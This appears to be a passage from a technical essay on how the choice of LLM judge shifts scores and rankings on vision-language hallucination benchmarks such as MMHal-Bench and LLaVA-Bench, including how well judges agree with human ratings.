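Copying such scores from one paper to another can produce absurd rankings. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) lists MMHal-Bench scores of 2.25 and 2.39 for two versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other teams had trained to hallucinate less. The untrained model scored 2.76 with gpt-4.1-mini as the judge, and listing that score with the other two would make both kinds of training look harmful.

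### A change of judge compared with a typical improvement

The results of Amirloo and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because both judges received the same questions, annotations and prompt. Their main results cover twelve models: three sizes of LLaVA-1.6 and nine further-trained versions of the smallest. Replacing text-only GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which could see the images, changed a model's score by an average of 0.10 points, up or down.

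That is close to a typical claimed improvement. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* reports gains of 0.02, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.20 on its four models, an average of 0.135.

The effect can be much larger for a single training method. The version trained on both fixed pairs and the model's own new answers scored 0.12 points below the untrained model with the text-only judge, but 0.35 points above it with the judge that saw the image. Changing the judge moved the estimated effect of training by 0.47 points, more than three times the average ReWEIGH gain.

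The text-only judge rated six of the nine trained versions below the untrained model, but the image-seeing judge rated only one below it. Much of this difference is due to the untrained model's score, which is the baseline for all nine comparisons and fell by 0.20 with the image-seeing judge. An error in that average would make all nine versions look better or worse together.

### Why a ranking can survive when the scores move

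Let J be a model's average score from the old judge. Its score from the new judge can be written as

J′ = a + bJ + e,

where a and b are the same for every model and e is a shift specific to that model. A stricter judge has a lower a, and a judge that uses less of the scale has a smaller b. Neither changes the order, provided b is positive. Two models change places only if the difference between their values of e outweighs b times the gap between them.

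In *MIA-Bench* (2024), which tests how well vision-language models follow instructions, the shift was nearly uniform across three versions of GPT-4o used as judges. They gave GPT-4o's own answers 91.0, 89.9 and 89.7 out of 100. They gave the answers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 68.4, 66.0 and 66.8, so the gap stayed between 22.6 and 23.9 points. The smaller GPT-4o mini was a much stricter judge and gave GPT-4o's answers 81.4.

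The specific shifts matter more when models have similar scores. Both of Amirloo and colleagues' judges ranked the three sizes of LLaVA-1.6 in the same order, with the largest first. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.85 across all twelve models, but only 0.56 without the two larger models. A change of judge that keeps small and large models in the same order can therefore still reorder training methods for a single model.

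In text-only grading, a likely source of these shifts is how each judge treats details in an answer that are missing from the image annotation. If the new judge accepts such details more readily than the old one, models that write long answers gain the most.

### Fixed reference answers and a moving relative score

A LLaVA-Bench score is the tested model's total divided by the total for GPT-4's stored reference answers. This division doesn't protect the score against a change of judge. The judge grades the reference answers again each time, so a new judge changes both totals.

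The relative score stays the same only if the new judge multiplies both totals by the same factor. If it instead takes one point off every answer, a model averaging 6 against a reference average of 8 falls from 75 (6/8) to 71 (5/7). The same deduction would raise a relative score that was above 100.

The MT-Bench figures show the likely size of this effect. The average first-turn score fell from 4.08 to 3.05, and the average second-turn score from 2.64 to 1.88. If the first-turn figures were the scores of the reference answers and the second-turn figures were those of a tested model, the relative score would drop from 64.7 to 61.6. Dividing by the reference would remove most of the 26% fall, but the remaining 3 points are as large as many differences between published LLaVA-Bench results.

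Replacing the judge may also change the reference answers' scores more than the tested model's. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers in 2023, and a new judge could score their style lower without changing newer models' scores. Relative scores would then rise even though no model had improved.

### "LLaVA-Bench" with a different test inside

Some recent papers report LLaVA-Bench results from a judge model that receives the image as input. They keep the benchmark's 24 In-the-Wild images but replace most of the original grading procedure. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, used GPT-4V as the judge to test a method that edits a model's weights to reduce hallucination. The SHIELD team used GPT-4o.

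| | Original LLaVA-Bench | *Nullu* | *SHIELD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's information about the image | Hand-written description | The image | The image |
| Task for the tested model | 60 different questions | The benchmark's images and questions | "Please describe this image in detail" |
| Answers in one judge prompt | Tested model's and GPT-4's reference | Two tested models' | Four tested models' |
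| What the judge scores | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail together | Accuracy and detail separately | Correctness and detail separately |
| Reported result | Percentage of the reference's total | Average out of 10 | Average out of 10 |

Nullu raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy score from 5.89 to 6.53 and its detail score from 5.02 to 5.59. These scores can't be converted into relative scores because there is no reference answer to divide by. Multiplying 5.89 by ten gives 58.9, well below the original LLaVA's 67.3, even though LLaVA-1.5 was designed to improve on that model.

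The judge's task has changed as well. The printed *Nullu* prompt has GPT-4V rate two descriptions of an image but doesn't include the question. In the paper's example, the two answers explain what a scene from *Titanic* means for the story. Without the question, the judge can check whether the people and the ship are in the picture, but not whether the answer is relevant or helpful, which the original instructions required it to judge. The new criteria, which include giving no credit for invented details, are better suited to a test of hallucination.

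Even the image-based results are not comparable with one another, because *Nullu* and *SHIELD* used different judges, tasks and numbers of competing answers. LLaVA-1.5 without any added method gets 5.89 for accuracy in *Nullu* but 4.9 for correctness in *SHIELD*. Both prompts include an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, but this may not remove position bias.

*Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) uses the same prompt wording as *Nullu*, so this version of the test is becoming a minor standard. This version solves the problem of missing annotations but reintroduces a risk that RefoMB's developers wanted to avoid, that the judge misreads the image.

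### How well newer judges match human scores

*LLaVA-Critic* (2025) addresses the problem of judge models being withdrawn with an open model, also called LLaVA-Critic, trained to grade answers about images. Researchers can keep a copy and use the same judge indefinitely. In the paper's 2024 preprint, the 7-billion-parameter version has an average correlation of 0.314 with human scores on the MLLM-as-a-Judge data. That is about twice the 0.151 of LLaVA-OneVision, a general model of the same size, but well below GPT-4V's 0.490.

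*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-Critic, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 5,717 answers from the same benchmark. One person had rated each answer from 1 to 5. The judges matched the human score exactly on 32% to 34% of answers and came within one point on 70% to 76%.

These figures are even weaker than they look, because a judge that always answered "4" would come within one point of the human score 76% of the time, as often as the best of the three judges. It would match the human score exactly 31% of the time, since people gave a 4 to 1,791 of the answers.

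The judges do contain information that a constant score lacks, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.46. Kumar and colleagues report each judge's average error at every level of human score, from which its average score follows:

| Human score | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
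| 5 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

All three judges' average scores rise with the human score, but over a much narrower range. If human raters gave every answer from one model a 2 and every answer from another a 4, the second model would lead by 0.89 points with LLaVA-Critic as the judge, 0.52 with Phi-4 and 1.42 with Gemini. The models would rank in the same order each time, but the size of the lead would depend mostly on the judge.

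Part of this narrowing may come from the human ratings. When only one person rates an answer, some of the 1s are too harsh and some of the 5s too generous, so even a perfect judge would seem to avoid the extremes. On Polaris, a set of image captions with several raters each, LLaVA-Critic's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Kumar and colleagues credit the cleaner ratings and the better-defined task, but the comparison can't separate the two. Phi-4's correlation was only 0.13 on the same captions, so good ratings don't ensure that a judge will agree with people.

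They also calculated how wide a range around the judge's score must be to contain the human score 90% of the time. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge data, it was about 3 points on a scale that spans only 4. With LLaVA-Critic as the judge, the range for LLaVA-Bench questions was 2.9 points, and the correlation was just 0.24.

The paper's title slightly overstates how well the judge ranks. The paper's correlations are for single answers, and values below 0.5 mean that the judge often puts two answers in the wrong order. The judge may still rank whole models much better, since random errors average out over many answers.

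### Text-only grading in 2026

Researchers still use text-only judges, mainly to test methods for reducing hallucination in open vision-language models. *DA-DPO* (2026), which trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, used the official GPT-4 scripts for LLaVA-Bench and apparently for MMHal-Bench. The ReWEIGH team graded MMHal-Bench with a fixed version of gpt-4.1-mini, so others can repeat the grading as long as OpenAI offers that version.

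*Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) used both approaches in its experiments. For LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4o received the image and two competing answers, with "naturalness" as an extra criterion. For MMHal-Bench, it used the original text annotations without the images. GPT-4o could have processed those images too, so the text-only format is now optional. The main reason to keep it is probably continuity with earlier work, although changing the judge has already broken much of that.

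These papers usually report MMHal-Bench alongside other tests, such as AMBER, POPE or CHAIR. The important comparison is between a model with and without the new method, scored by the same judge. This avoids the worst problems of changing judges, but the differences are often tiny. For example, ReWEIGH lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 51.04% to 48.96%, a difference of two answers out of 96.

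The benchmark also has little room left to measure progress in newer models. gpt-4.1-mini flagged hallucinations in only 15 of 96 answers from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025, both with and without ReWEIGH. With counts this low, a few false alarms could make up a large share of the reported hallucinations, though a person could check all 15 answers against the images in a few minutes.
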